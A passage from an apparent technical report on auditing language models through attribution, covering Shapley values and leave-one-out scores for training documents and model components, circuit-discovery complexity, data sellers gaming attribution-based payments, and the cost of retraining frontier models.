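An auditor can test whether a list of influential documents matters as a group by removing the documents, retraining the model, and comparing the result with that of removing a random set of the same size. This test does not require a complete list or accurate scores. To divide payment or blame, an auditor needs correct scores for all documents, including the many with small effects, and a total that matches the behaviour. Matlin and colleagues warn that adding up document scores does not give the effect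 of a group, and that an estimate for one kind of change to the data does not justify conclusions about another.

Dagli and colleagues' test for leaked exam questions shows how different these tasks are. They fine-tuned models with 0.5 billion parameters on web text containing 100 copies each of several mathematics problems. The models solved 82% to 90% of the leaked problems and about a tenth of the others. For 62% of the leaked problems, LoGra placed the matching training example among its 100 highest or 100 lowest scores, compared with about 1% for random choice. Combining LoGra with STRIDE raised the share to 74%.

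That is good enough to raise suspicion of a leak. But in one model that the researchers examined closely, LoGra gave strongly negative scores to the matching examples for 27% of the leaked problems, as if training on them had made the model worse at those problems, and scores near zero for another 40%. AirRep found 92% of the leaked examples, but it did so about equally well whether or not the model had memorised the problem, so it was detecting identical text rather than an effect of training.

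The tests also cover very different model sizes and kinds of training.

| Test | Largest model | What the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE and LoGra, pretraining | 1.38 billion parameters | Loss after training on random subsets |
| Token-level influence, toxicity | 1 billion | Toxicity after penalising chosen tokens |
| AdamW influence and EK-FAC, short continued training | 7 billion | Loss after removing one passage |
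| TRAK, EK-FAC and others, invented facts | 4 billion | Rank of the documents that state a fact |
| EK-FAC, abstention and refusal | 7 billion | Behaviour after changing 2.5% of fine-tuning data |
| STRIDE and LoGra, leaked problems | 0.5 billion | Rank of the leaked examples |

None of these experiments repeated pretraining on altered data for a model above 1.38 billion parameters. The results for models with 4 and 7 billion parameters come from fine-tuning or very short runs. Liu, Zhou and colleagues also ran their library on a model with 110 billion parameters, using four GPUs and 512 training sequences, but they measured only speed and memory. Their experiment shows that gradient scores can be computed at that size, but not whether the scores are accurate.

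## Can a behaviour be attributed to parts of the model?

When the players are a model's components, such as neurons, attention heads (units that move information between positions in a text) or whole layers, each query is a forward pass with every component outside the coalition switched off. An auditor can therefore run millions of queries, but the values are harder to interpret because they depend on the method the auditor uses to switch off a component and on whether other components compensate for its absence.

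### The number of forward passes

A language model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads has 1,024 heads. With permutation sampling, one random order takes 1,024 queries. Suppose $v$ is the probability of a particular answer, close to 1 in the full model and close to 0 with every head off. The average Shapley value is then about 0.001. If a head's contributions have a standard deviation of 0.02, estimating its value with a 95% margin of error of 0.001 takes

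$$\left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.02}{0.001}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}540$$

orders, or about 1.6 million forward passes. At 1,000 short prompts a second, that is 26 minutes for one prompt and less than two days for a hundred.

A guarantee that doesn't assume a standard deviation takes longer. If contributions can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 217 million passes to keep every head's error below 0.01 with 95% probability, which takes two and a half days at the same speed. Forward passes also have no training noise, so the same prompt with the same heads switched off gives the same output, apart from rounding.

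Smaller components bring back some of the difficulty. Researchers often study the latents of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to express a layer's activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Many latents correspond to recognisable features of the text. *MinShap* (2026) defines a game in which these latents are the players and those outside the coalition are set to zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses 425,984 latents for Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. Evaluating a single random order of them would take seven minutes, and the average Shapley value would be about 400 times smaller than for the heads. Only 10,700 to 31,100 latents received a nonzero attribution score on any one example, so an auditor could start with those.

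### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou describe their 2020 method, *Neuron Shapley*, as the first efficient way to estimate components' Shapley values in arbitrarily large models. It starts with the full network and removes filters one at a time in random order. Once accuracy falls below a threshold, it stops and records a contribution of zero for every filter still in place.

The method also uses adaptive sampling to find the 100 most valuable filters. It stops sampling a filter once that filter's confidence interval no longer contains the 100th-highest estimate, because the filter is then clearly in or out of the top 100. On a face classifier with 2,976 filters, this took 8.7% of the samples that ordinary permutation sampling needed, and the values from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.988.

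Calculating Shapley values for Inception-v3's 17,216 filters took 21 hours on 100 machines. Ghorbani and Zou give the total as about 45 million forward passes. Their other figures, 3,000 orders of removing filters, most with fewer than 1,500 removals, suggest about a tenth as many queries, each on a batch of 128 images.

Removing the 20 most valuable filters reduced accuracy from 74% to 8%, and removing 30 reduced it to chance. Choosing filters by neuron conductance, a gradient-based method, required removing about twice as many for the same drop in accuracy. In the face classifier, switching off the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy on Black women's faces from 54.7% to 81.9%.

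Another test used images altered slightly to fool Inception-v3. Removing 16 filters cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 74% to 67%. Ghorbani and Zou warn that an attacker who knew which filters were missing could design a new attack.

Removing a random 10% of Inception-v3's filters is enough to break the network, so the filters' Shapley values come almost entirely from coalitions with more than 90% of the filters. Banzhaf values, which depend on coalitions of about half the filters, would be close to zero for every filter.

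### Regression on random ablations

Researchers call switching a component off "ablation". In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) present COAR, which applies the datamodel method to components instead of documents. COAR ablates a random 5% or 10% of the components, few enough to avoid badly damaging the network, and records the output on one input. It repeats this tens of thousands of times.

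A component's weight estimates how much it adds, on average, when 90% or 95% of the model is left intact. Because every sampled subset has the same size, the weights are only determined up to a constant shared by all components. They are therefore useful for comparing components and predicting the effects of ablations, but they don't divide up the whole output as Shapley values do.

Shah and colleagues used 100,000 random ablations of ResNet-50, an image classifier with 22,720 filters, to predict the effects of new ablations. When the new ablations covered 5% of the filters, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the measured outputs, compared with 0.34 for predictions from leave-one-out effects. A correlation of 0.65 corresponds to about 42% of the variance. The method also gave useful predictions for the language models GPT-2 and Phi-2.

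One experiment with COAR resembles an audit with a known answer. The researchers trained a small classifier on images in which half of the aeroplanes carried a blue square. As a result, adding the square to other images reduced the model's accuracy from 89% to 37%. Using ten pairs of images with and without the square, COAR identified 25 of the model's 2,306 filters as most responsible. Switching them off raised accuracy on images with the square to 84% and changed accuracy on ordinary images by no more than one percentage point.

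### Heads and experts in language models

*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) is the closest equivalent to *Neuron Shapley* for a large language model. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues estimated Shapley values for the 256 experts of Mixtral-8x7B on arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. Experts are sub-networks. Each of the model's 32 layers has eight, and a router chooses which ones process each token.

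One expert in the first layer had a very high value on all three kinds of task. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16%, from 87.8%, whereas removing the other seven experts in that layer made little difference. Dixit and colleagues then used the values from the arithmetic task to choose which experts to remove while the model solved school mathematics problems, on which it normally scored about 65%. Removing the 40 most valuable experts reduced the score to zero, while removing the 70 least valuable reduced it by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-value expert. The arithmetic values therefore identified experts that also mattered on a related task.

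Other recent papers use the name "Shapley" for games that don't involve switching components off. *SHAPE* (2026) scores experts by the combinations that the router chooses, and explicitly does not try to recover exact Shapley values. In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026), the scores are for a separate classifier that uses measurements of the heads to predict whether the model's answer is correct. A head can help predict a wrong answer even if it didn't cause it.

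*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) defines a coalition's utility as the joint entropy of the positions its heads attend to most, which measures how varied those positions are. Its formula for Shapley values considers only single heads and pairs, and the term for pairs has the wrong sign. If two heads always attend to the same position and each has entropy $H$, their joint entropy is also $H$, so their Shapley values should be $H/2$ each. The formula gives each of them $1.5H$, which rewards duplication. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of GPT-2's heads still did less damage than removing random heads, but at removal rates up to about 12%, removing random heads sometimes did less damage.

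An auditor who only wants to rank components may not need Shapley values. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares several ways of ranking heads and larger blocks on ten language tasks, giving each method about 2,000 backward passes. The paper's own method, which learns which components to keep, scored highest on all ten.

### What "off" means

An auditor can remove a document from the training set without putting anything in its place. To switch off a component, however, the auditor has to replace its output, because the network's later layers always need some input from it. Common replacements are zero, the component's average output over many inputs, and its output on one other input.

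Suppose two heads, A and B, each output 1 if a prompt is in English and −1 if it is in any other language. The next layer adds the two outputs and caps the sum at 1 to get the model's score for replying in English. Three quarters of all prompts are in English, so each head's average output is 0.5. The auditor wants to know why the model replied in English to an English prompt.

| Replacement output | Score, both off | Score, one on | Score, both on | Leave-one-out effect of each | Shapley value of each |
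|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average (0.5) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| From a French prompt (−1) | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

The Shapley values add up to the difference between the scores with both heads on and both off. They are correct in every row, but each row defines a different game. When zeros replace the heads' outputs, the heads share the credit. When averages replace them, neither head has any effect, because two half-strength signals are enough to reach the cap. When outputs from a French prompt replace them, both heads are necessary, and even their leave-one-out effects are large. If that prompt were also in English, all the effects would be zero.

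Neither head ever outputs 0 or 0.5 in normal use. Shah and colleagues caution that ablation pushes the network's activations away from their usual range rather than removing a component. Ghorbani and Zou chose averages to limit this problem, since an average at least preserves the typical strength of the signal. Using the head's output on another input gives a value that really occurs, but the result then depends on which input the auditor picks. A finding that one head caused a behaviour is incomplete unless the auditor states which replacement was used, and it is more convincing if it holds for several replacements.

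### Components that take over

Now suppose that only head A detects English. Head B outputs 0 while A is working and 1 when A's output is zero. If the auditor replaces the output of a removed head with zero, the score is 1 with either head or both, and 0 with neither. This is the same game as in the table's first row, so A and B again get 0.5 each, even though B contributed nothing to the reply.

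Two heads that work side by side get the same scores in the game as one head, A, with a backup, B. An auditor can tell the two cases apart by looking at B's output in the unmodified run, or by holding B at that output while switching A off. If B is a backup, the score then falls from 1 to 0, which shows that A produced the behaviour. In a real model, the auditor would first have to suspect that B was a backup.

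Training partly determines how well components can stand in for each other. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second version of their face classifier with dropout, which randomly disabled half of its filters at each step. The filters' Shapley values were closer to zero than in the first version, and removing the most valuable filters did less damage, although removing 30 of them still destroyed the network's performance.

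*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies a direct test for backups, which checks whether a behaviour survives the removal of each possible group of up to $k$ components from a suspect set. The test is intractable in general for large sets but manageable for small ones. A set of 20 heads has about a million possible groups, and testing them all would take about 17 minutes at 1,000 forward passes a second.

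### The search for circuits

Many interpretability researchers look for a circuit, a small part of the network that reproduces a behaviour by itself, instead of giving every component a share of the credit. In the example with two English detectors and zeros as replacements, A and B are each a circuit. A search that stops at A would not reveal that B can produce the same behaviour, whereas Shapley values give both a share.

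Finding small circuits is also computationally hard. Adolfi and colleagues analysed multi-layer perceptrons, the plain networks that also make up a large part of a transformer. Deciding whether a network has a circuit within a given size limit that reproduces its output on one input is NP-complete. If the circuit has to match the network on all possible inputs, the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder. Counting the circuits for one input is #P-complete.

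Accepting a circuit slightly larger than the smallest one does not make the search easy in general. Under standard conjectures, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum, or within any percentage the user chooses. The problem stays hard for networks with few layers, and similar results hold for finding a small set of neurons whose replacement changes the output.

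Adolfi and colleagues also found that a quasi-minimal circuit is easier to find. Such a circuit reproduces the output and contains at least one known component whose removal would stop it from doing so. The auditor can find one by switching components off in a fixed order and repeatedly halving the list, as in the earlier search for a necessary document. This takes about 10 queries for 1,024 heads, but the circuit can still contain hundreds of unnecessary heads.

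A popular automated method goes through a model's components one at a time and deletes each one whose removal has little effect. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this method is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to solve the hard problems, which would explain why its circuits are often too large or fail on new inputs. Trained networks could have structure that makes the search easier than in the worst case, but Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this.

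### Circuits with proofs

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) presents an algorithm for finding circuits that provably match the full network across a continuous region of inputs. The algorithm connects the network and a copy of the circuit to the same input and uses a verifier, a program that can prove limits on a network's output over a whole region. It then goes through the components one by one and deletes each only if the verifier proves that the two outputs will stay within a set tolerance of each other.

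For comparison, they ran the same algorithm with a check on sampled inputs instead of a proof. They then tested how many of the resulting circuits matched the network throughout the region.

| Images | Circuits from sampling that matched throughout | Time per circuit, sampling | Time per circuit, with proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.5% | 0.23 seconds | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 0.31 seconds | 10 minutes |
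| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 0.11 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |

Most circuits that looked right on sampled inputs failed on some nearby input. The circuits with proofs all matched the model, by construction, and were only slightly larger.

Hadad and colleagues also test circuits against more than one replacement for the outputs of switched-off components. They require a circuit to work for every value those outputs can take across a region of inputs. A circuit that passes does not depend on one arbitrary replacement, at least within that region. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found using zeros or averages as replacements passed. Zeros did better on CIFAR-10 and averages on the aircraft images.

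Deleting components one at a time can also stop too early, because a circuit may fail when any single component is removed but still work when some pair is removed. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if adding components never breaks a working circuit, and they give conditions on the input and replacement regions that guarantee that property.

The experiments used small vision networks, with circuits of about 5 to 66 neurons or filters. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers are still limited for state-of-the-art models. An auditor of a large language model would have to rely on sampled tests, which missed most of the failures in these experiments.

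### From components back to training data

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, January 2026) uses influence functions to trace individual model components back to the training data. The method measures how well one attention head performs its particular function, instead of measuring the model's answer. It restricts the gradients and the curvature matrix to that head's own weights, which makes the calculation much smaller.

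Chen and colleagues mainly studied induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and "A" appears again, an induction head makes "B" more likely. These heads form during a short period of training. The researchers scored all the training text from that period for Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, then repeated the training with up to 10% of the samples removed or duplicated.

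Removing the training samples with the highest influence scores delayed or weakened the induction heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random samples had little effect. Much of the influential text was highly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX and meaningless strings. The models' ability to use earlier text to predict later text rose and fell with the strength of the heads, which supports the theory that induction heads contribute to this ability.

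The influential samples affected the timing of the induction heads' formation more than whether they formed at all. The heads eventually reached similar strength with or without the changes to the data, and they kept developing even when the researchers masked a random 95% of the samples during the critical period. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads are a product of the training data as a whole. An auditor would therefore be wrong to name the top-scoring documents as the cause of an induction head, although those documents did speed up its formation.

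Chen and colleagues also computed scores for models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but did not retrain them to check the results. At any model size, the method counts only a document's direct effect on the chosen head's weights. Induction heads rely on other heads in earlier layers, which record the token that came before each position. A document that trained those earlier heads may therefore receive a low score even if it was essential to the behaviour.

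## Does a correct Shapley value answer an auditor's question?

Even with unlimited computation, a document's exact Shapley value would depend on what the auditor counted as one player and how the auditor scored the behaviour. It would also be an average of the document's effect over training sets that no developer would use, so a document could have a positive value even if removing it from the actual training set changed nothing.

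### One document or two

In the example with coded instructions, document A has a Shapley value of 2/3, and the keys B and C have 1/6 each. Now suppose that one supplier owns both keys and the auditor treats this supplier as a single player. The game then has two players, and the behaviour needs both. The player who arrives second gets the credit, so A has a value of 1/2. A's value falls even though the documents, the model and the behaviour are the same, because A now arrives before either key in half of the orders instead of a third.

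The owner of the keys therefore gets 1/2 by entering them together but 1/3 by entering them separately. Splitting raises the combined value of parts that need each other. Suppose A's owner cuts A in half, and the behaviour requires both halves. Key B now completes the behaviour only if it arrives third, after both halves and before C. This happens in 2 of the 24 orders, so each key's value falls to 1/12, and A's owner gets 5/6 instead of 2/3.

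Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, show that when all $n$ players in a game are necessary, a player who splits into $k$ necessary parts multiplies its total share by $nk/(n+k-1)$. With two players, the share rises from 1/2 to $k/(k+1)$, which approaches the whole amount as $k$ grows. In such games, splitting would appeal to a supplier hoping for payment but not to one fearing blame.

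Copying data can also raise a seller's total Shapley value. In an example from *A Marketplace for Data* (2018), two sellers offer the same data and get 1/2 each. If one of them enters a second copy, each of the three identical entries gets 1/3, so that seller gets 2/3. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that copying raises the copier's total whenever returns diminish and copies add nothing to the utility. The first copy brings the largest gain. In these games, copying does not raise the copier's total under the Banzhaf value or leave-one-out.

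*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) shows how copying data changes Shapley values, using a classifier of handwritten digits. One party supplied zeros and eights. The other supplied twos and eights, then entered up to four copies of its data. As the number of copies increased, the copier's combined value rose and the honest party's fell.

In the coded-instructions example, however, B's owner gains nothing from a second copy. Each of the three keys is then worth 1/12, so the owner's two copies total 1/6, the same as before. The second copy also lowers C's value to 1/12 and raises A's to 3/4. A third copy would reduce the owner's total to 3/20. The theorem does not apply here because a key contributes nothing until A is present, which means returns don't always diminish.

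### Group values that resist manipulation

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call splitting a dataset among several nominal owners a "shell company attack". They prove that it raises the attacker's expected total when all the data come from the same distribution and average performance follows the common pattern of gains from extra data shrinking more and more slowly.

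To prevent this, they add an axiom called faithfulness, which requires that a group's value not depend on how the other players are grouped. Together with group versions of the usual axioms, it leaves only the rule that a group's value is the sum of its members' individual Shapley values. Under this rule, A gets 2/3 and the keys get 1/3 in total, whoever owns them. Lee and colleagues also provide a way to estimate a group's total without first estimating every member's value.

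The rule still takes the individual data points as given, so the owner of A could gain by splitting the document in two. Burnat and Davidson address changes to the data. They prove that no payment rule can both give every registered account its exact Shapley value and prevent people from gaining by opening more accounts. Their method therefore gives up exact Shapley values for accounts. It groups items that appear to be versions of the same thing, keeps a standard representative of each group, and computes Shapley values with the groups as players. The owners of the items in a group then share its value.

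The method was tested on a simulated market in which eight providers each supplied 60 examples. The table gives the attacker's total payment as a multiple of what the attacker would have earned by reporting honestly.

| Attack | Shapley values of accounts | Groups based on similarity | Groups based on true ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split data among three accounts | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Split data and add exact copies | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
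| Split data and add near-copies | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Grouping by similarity stopped the copying attacks but had no effect on a plain split, because the separate parts of a dataset need not resemble each other. Loosening the similarity threshold merged data from unrelated providers and raised the gain from a plain split to 1.84. The right threshold also depended on the kind of data, and strict thresholds that worked for images missed near-copies of news text. To detect a plain split, an auditor needs evidence from outside the data, such as account or licence records.

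### The choice of score

An auditor also has to turn the behaviour into a number, and two reasonable ways of doing so can divide the credit differently. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.01 when neither of two documents is in its training set, 0.1 with only the first, 0.02 with only the second, and 0.5 with both. The first document gets 58% of the credit for the increase if the utility is the probability, and 71% if it is the logarithm of the probability.

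The choice of performance measure can reverse much of a ranking. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2025) compares Shapley rankings on eight datasets using two standard measures of a classifier's performance, accuracy and the F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases. Kendall's $\tau$ between the two rankings ranged from 0.95 on one dataset to −0.47 on another, where the rankings disagreed about the order of almost three quarters of all pairs. Banzhaf rankings were more consistent than Shapley rankings across the two measures on seven of the datasets and less consistent on the eighth.

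Some of the choices are easy to overlook. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* gives the example of an ordinary regression with 100 variables and 1,000 records. The method has no unique solution for fewer than 100 records, so the analyst must either change it for small coalitions or declare them worthless. Neither decision affects the model trained on all the data, but these coalitions carry a tenth of the weight in the Shapley value. The paper also shows that a biased analyst can, with little computation, search through defensible scores for one that favours particular data. An auditor could guard against suspicion of such bias by publishing the score before computing any values.

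### Values that cannot choose a dataset

Even with an agreed score, Shapley values leave out most of the information about how documents combine. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* illustrates this with three data sources and a test that covers three topics equally. In one case, each source covers a different topic. In the other, sources 1 and 2 both cover the same two topics, and source 3 covers the third. Every source has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases, but removing source 1 lowers the score by a third in the first case and has no effect in the second.

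The paper proves a general version of this result. For any list of Shapley values, there are two utility functions that both produce it but rank two training sets in opposite orders. Someone who knows only the values therefore cannot guarantee choosing the better set more reliably than a coin toss. The theorem allows any utility function, including many that no real training procedure would produce.

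An auditor deciding what to delete can run into the same problem. Suppose a behaviour appears if the training set contains both D and E, or both F and G. By symmetry, each of the four documents has a Shapley value of 1/4. Deleting D and F removes the behaviour, but deleting D and E does not. The auditor can't tell this from the Shapley values, because all four are equal.

The paper also identifies cases where Shapley values work well. If the utility is an increasing function of a sum of separate scores, one per document, then the $k$ documents with the highest Shapley values always form a best training set of size $k$. The coded-instructions example fits this description if A has a score of 2, each key has a score of 1, and the behaviour appears when the total reaches 3. The example with two pairs does not fit, because no scores can meet its conditions. D and E would have to reach the threshold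 together, as would F and G, so the four scores would add up to at least twice the threshold. But D and F would have to fall short, as would E and G, so the same four scores would also add up to less than twice the threshold, which is a contradiction.

Choosing data by Shapley value also gives the right set when a dataset mixes good and bad examples and replacing a bad one with a good one never hurts. In experiments with logistic regression, training sets chosen this way were about as good as random ones when all the labels were correct. When many labels were wrong, the chosen sets came close to or exceeded the best of 50,000 random sets. Success at finding mislabelled data is therefore weak evidence that Shapley values can rank ordinary documents.

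### Training sets that nobody would use

The Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight, so half of the weight falls on training sets with less than half of the data, and a tenth on sets with less than a tenth. The comparison between the actual training set of $n$ documents and the same set without the document in question gets only $1/n$ of the weight, or one millionth for a million documents.

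Lee and colleagues warn that filling in zeros or random scores for coalitions too small to train a language model could badly distort the Shapley values.

An auditor who wants to know whether the behaviour would have appeared without key B needs B's leave-one-out effect, which is zero. To learn what would happen without either key, the auditor can query the coalition {A}. B's Shapley value of 1/6 is its average contribution across random orders of arrival, and no single change to the actual training set has an effect of that size.

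### Irrelevant features with high scores

Some critics argue that this averaging makes Shapley values misleading as explanations. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, built a small decision tree with four on-off features. It outputs 1 if feature 1 is off and exactly one of the other three is on, and 0 otherwise. They asked why the output is 0 when all four features are off.

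When features 2, 3 and 4 are off, that output is guaranteed whatever value feature 1 takes, so Marques-Silva and Huang call feature 1 irrelevant. Its SHAP score is still the largest in size, at 0.172, compared with −0.120 for each of the others. This is because the score also covers cases where the other features vary at random, and in those cases an output of 1 is more likely when feature 1 is off.

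They then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four on-off features. In 62% of these functions, an irrelevant feature had a larger score than a relevant one for at least one of the 16 inputs. In 1.9%, an irrelevant feature had the largest score of all for at least one input. Across all combinations of function and input, the figures are 10% and 0.16%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of on-off features.

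*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) describes the reverse error, in which a feature that is essential to a classifier's prediction has a score of exactly zero. This can happen when the feature raises the average output in some coalitions and lowers it in others, so that its contributions cancel.

Neither error can occur in the simplest kind of data audit, where a behaviour is either present or absent and adding data never removes it. No document can make a negative contribution in this case, so contributions cannot cancel. If adding a document to a set produces the behaviour, the enlarged set contains a minimal sufficient group, meaning one that produces the behaviour but would not if any of its documents were removed. The added document must belong to that group. A document therefore has a positive Shapley value exactly when it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient group.

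This protection disappears when some data suppresses the behaviour, as safety training is meant to do. A document that makes a model more harmful alongside some texts and less harmful alongside others could have a Shapley value of zero, even though it affects the model in both cases. An auditor can look for this by reporting the spread of a document's marginal contributions as well as their average.

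### A division that no group would reject

Other critics accept the framework of cooperative games but prefer a different way of dividing the total. Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core*, argue for the core, the set of divisions that give every group of players at least as much as it could earn on its own. They reason that a group of data sellers paid less than that would do better to leave and train a model together.

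In the coded-instructions example, the Shapley values of A and B add up to 5/6, although A and B could produce the behaviour without C, which is worth 1. For A and B to receive 1 together, C must receive nothing. For A and C to receive 1 together, B must receive nothing. The core therefore gives everything to A.

Some games have no division that satisfies every group. If two sellers offer the same data and either could earn 1 alone, they cannot both get 1 from a total of 1. The least core then minimizes the largest shortfall, which gives them 1/2 each.

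Yan and Procaccia report that a standard choice from the least core satisfies all the Shapley axioms except additivity. They consider additivity unnecessary because an analyst can define the game on the whole test set instead of adding up values for separate questions. They also cite experiments in which the core predicted better than the Shapley value how people divide money in markets. An algorithm can find a division that meets the least core's guarantee for all but a small fraction of coalitions, using a number of sampled coalitions that grows in proportion to $n$. If the analyst also loosens the guarantee for every coalition by a small fixed amount, the number of samples grows only in proportion to $\log n$.

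In tests with up to 50,000 queries, removing the highest- or lowest-ranked data generally changed model performance more when the rankings came from the least core than when they came from two Shapley sampling methods. The difference was clear on synthetic data and slight on images. The Shapley estimates were still rough at 50,000 queries, so the tests do not show that exact Shapley values would have done worse.

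For an audit, the core has the same drawback as leave-one-out in this example, because it gives both keys zero. Zero may be a realistic price, since either key's owner could undercut the other, but it would mislead an auditor who took it to mean that the keys played no part in the behaviour. The threat to leave also matters only during a negotiation, and it is too late to withdraw documents once a model has been trained on them.

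### What the Shapley value does well

The Shapley axioms suit payments better than findings about causes. Someone dividing a fixed sum needs shares that add up to it, and should treat interchangeable suppliers equally. The criticism of additivity matters little, because Young derived the same formula without it. Averaging over hypothetical training sets is also easier to defend for payments, because it rewards a supplier whose data would have been useful in many circumstances, even if another supplier happened to provide a substitute.

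The averaging may also make a value's sign more stable. Wang, Lin and colleagues (*Helpful or Harmful Data?*, 2024) placed each of 50 training examples in five different datasets drawn from the same source and checked whether its score always had the same sign. They used the language model BERT, four text-classification tasks and three dataset sizes.

Leave-one-out scores changed sign at least once for 78% to 100% of the examples in 11 of the 12 tests. Signs assigned at random would change at least once for 94% of examples, so these scores often gave little indication of whether an example was generally helpful. For Shapley values, the figure was between 18% and 66%, and it was lower than for leave-one-out in the same 11 tests. In the twelfth test, which used 1,000 film-review sentences, it was 50% for Shapley values and 38% for leave-one-out.

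The advantage of Shapley values was smaller in larger datasets. With 2,000 training examples, between 44% and 66% of the Shapley values changed sign. Wang and colleagues estimated the values with kernel regression, a simpler substitute for fine-tuning, so some of the stability could come from the substitute. They explain the result with a theorem that compares upper limits on how often the two scores give the wrong sign. The upper limit is lower for Shapley values if an example's influence shrinks as the dataset grows and its contributions vary most in the largest coalitions, but this does not prove that the actual error rate is lower.

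A stable sign helps an auditor decide whether a document would be good or bad for models of this kind. It does not show what the document did to one particular model. Leave-one-out measures that effect directly if it is large enough to detect.

### Measuring the effect of one passage

In *Learned, Then Lost* (August 2026), Speck and Shepard tested whether changing one piece of text early in pretraining has a measurable effect on the finished model. They trained 32 copies of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch on 2.5 billion tokens, four with each of eight random seeds. The four models that shared a seed were bit-for-bit identical for the first 199 steps.

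At step 200 of 9,536, the researchers replaced one of the 256 rows of text in the batch for three of the four models. The new row contained a 194-token passage that was about a real person mentioned four times in the training data, about an invented person, or made of random characters. The fourth model, the twin, kept the original row. Training after that step was the same for all four, so any later difference came from the replaced row.

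Before training any models, Speck and Shepard registered their main measure, the loss barrier between a finished model and its twin. To calculate it, they blended the two models' weights in 21 proportions and recorded how far the loss rose above a straight line between the losses of the two originals. A high barrier indicates that training has led to distinctly different solutions. Speck and Shepard also registered their main comparison, between the passages about the invented person and those about the real one.

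The barriers differed by 0.0068 (p = 0.51), which is not a statistically significant difference. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.032 or more. The barriers averaged 0.15, compared with 4.9 between twins trained with different seeds. The registered comparison was between two passages, so its null result does not show that adding a passage has no effect. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of truth from that of familiarity, because the passage about the real person was both true and about someone the model had seen elsewhere.

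An analysis that the researchers had not registered showed that the models did learn the passages. Fifty steps after the replacement, models trained on a passage predicted it better than models trained on the other one. Their loss was lower by 0.039 for the invented person and 0.044 for the real one, and the difference had the same direction for all eight seeds. By the end of training, neither difference was detectable. For the invented person, the experiment would probably have detected an effect as large as the early one. For the real person, it could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.079, so a difference as large as the early one could have persisted unnoticed.

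These results show how much an attribution can depend on timing. In-Run Data Shapley would credit the passage for what the model learned from it at step 200, even if later training erased that learning. An ordinary Shapley value could also be positive, because it averages over training sets of different sizes, and the passage would make up a larger share of the small ones. An auditor could not conclude from either value that the passage still affected the finished model.

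The experiment covers only one small model and passages that appeared once, near the start of training. Text that appears often or late might leave a lasting effect. An auditor testing for such an effect would need a comparison passage as well as a twin. At the end of training, the loss of models given one passage differed from that of their twins by 0.052 on the other passage, which they had never seen, in the same direction for all eight seeds. Speck and Shepard attribute this to a general drift caused by replacing the row. An auditor who compared the models only with their twins could have mistaken that drift for the effect of a particular text.

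## What would an audit of a frontier model cost, and can an outsider check it?

Retraining the largest model with a published cost estimate would cost about half a billion dollars. An audit that needs a hundred retrainings would cost about $50 billion, which no outsider could afford and which would strain even the leading AI companies. An auditor can spend far less by limiting the audit to a few data sources and experimenting on small models. Alternatively, the developer can compute the scores and an outsider can check them with fewer training runs. Both approaches require access to training data, which commercial developers rarely give.

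### The price of one retraining

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. At a rental price of about $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $490 million. The estimate is uncertain because it relies on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. In September 2026, Epoch AI listed the training run for Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. Newer models may have used considerably more, because the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

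Grok 4 itself may also have cost more. The two estimates imply the chips ran at 57% of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15% to 35% for a similar chip with slower memory and connections. At 35%, the run would have cost about $800 million, unless xAI used faster, lower-precision arithmetic.

At $490 million each, a hundred retrainings would cost $49 billion. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, a rate of almost $40 billion a year. A hundred retrainings would be too few even to find ten necessary documents among a million, which takes about 200. Estimating a single small Shapley value can take tens of millions of retrainings.

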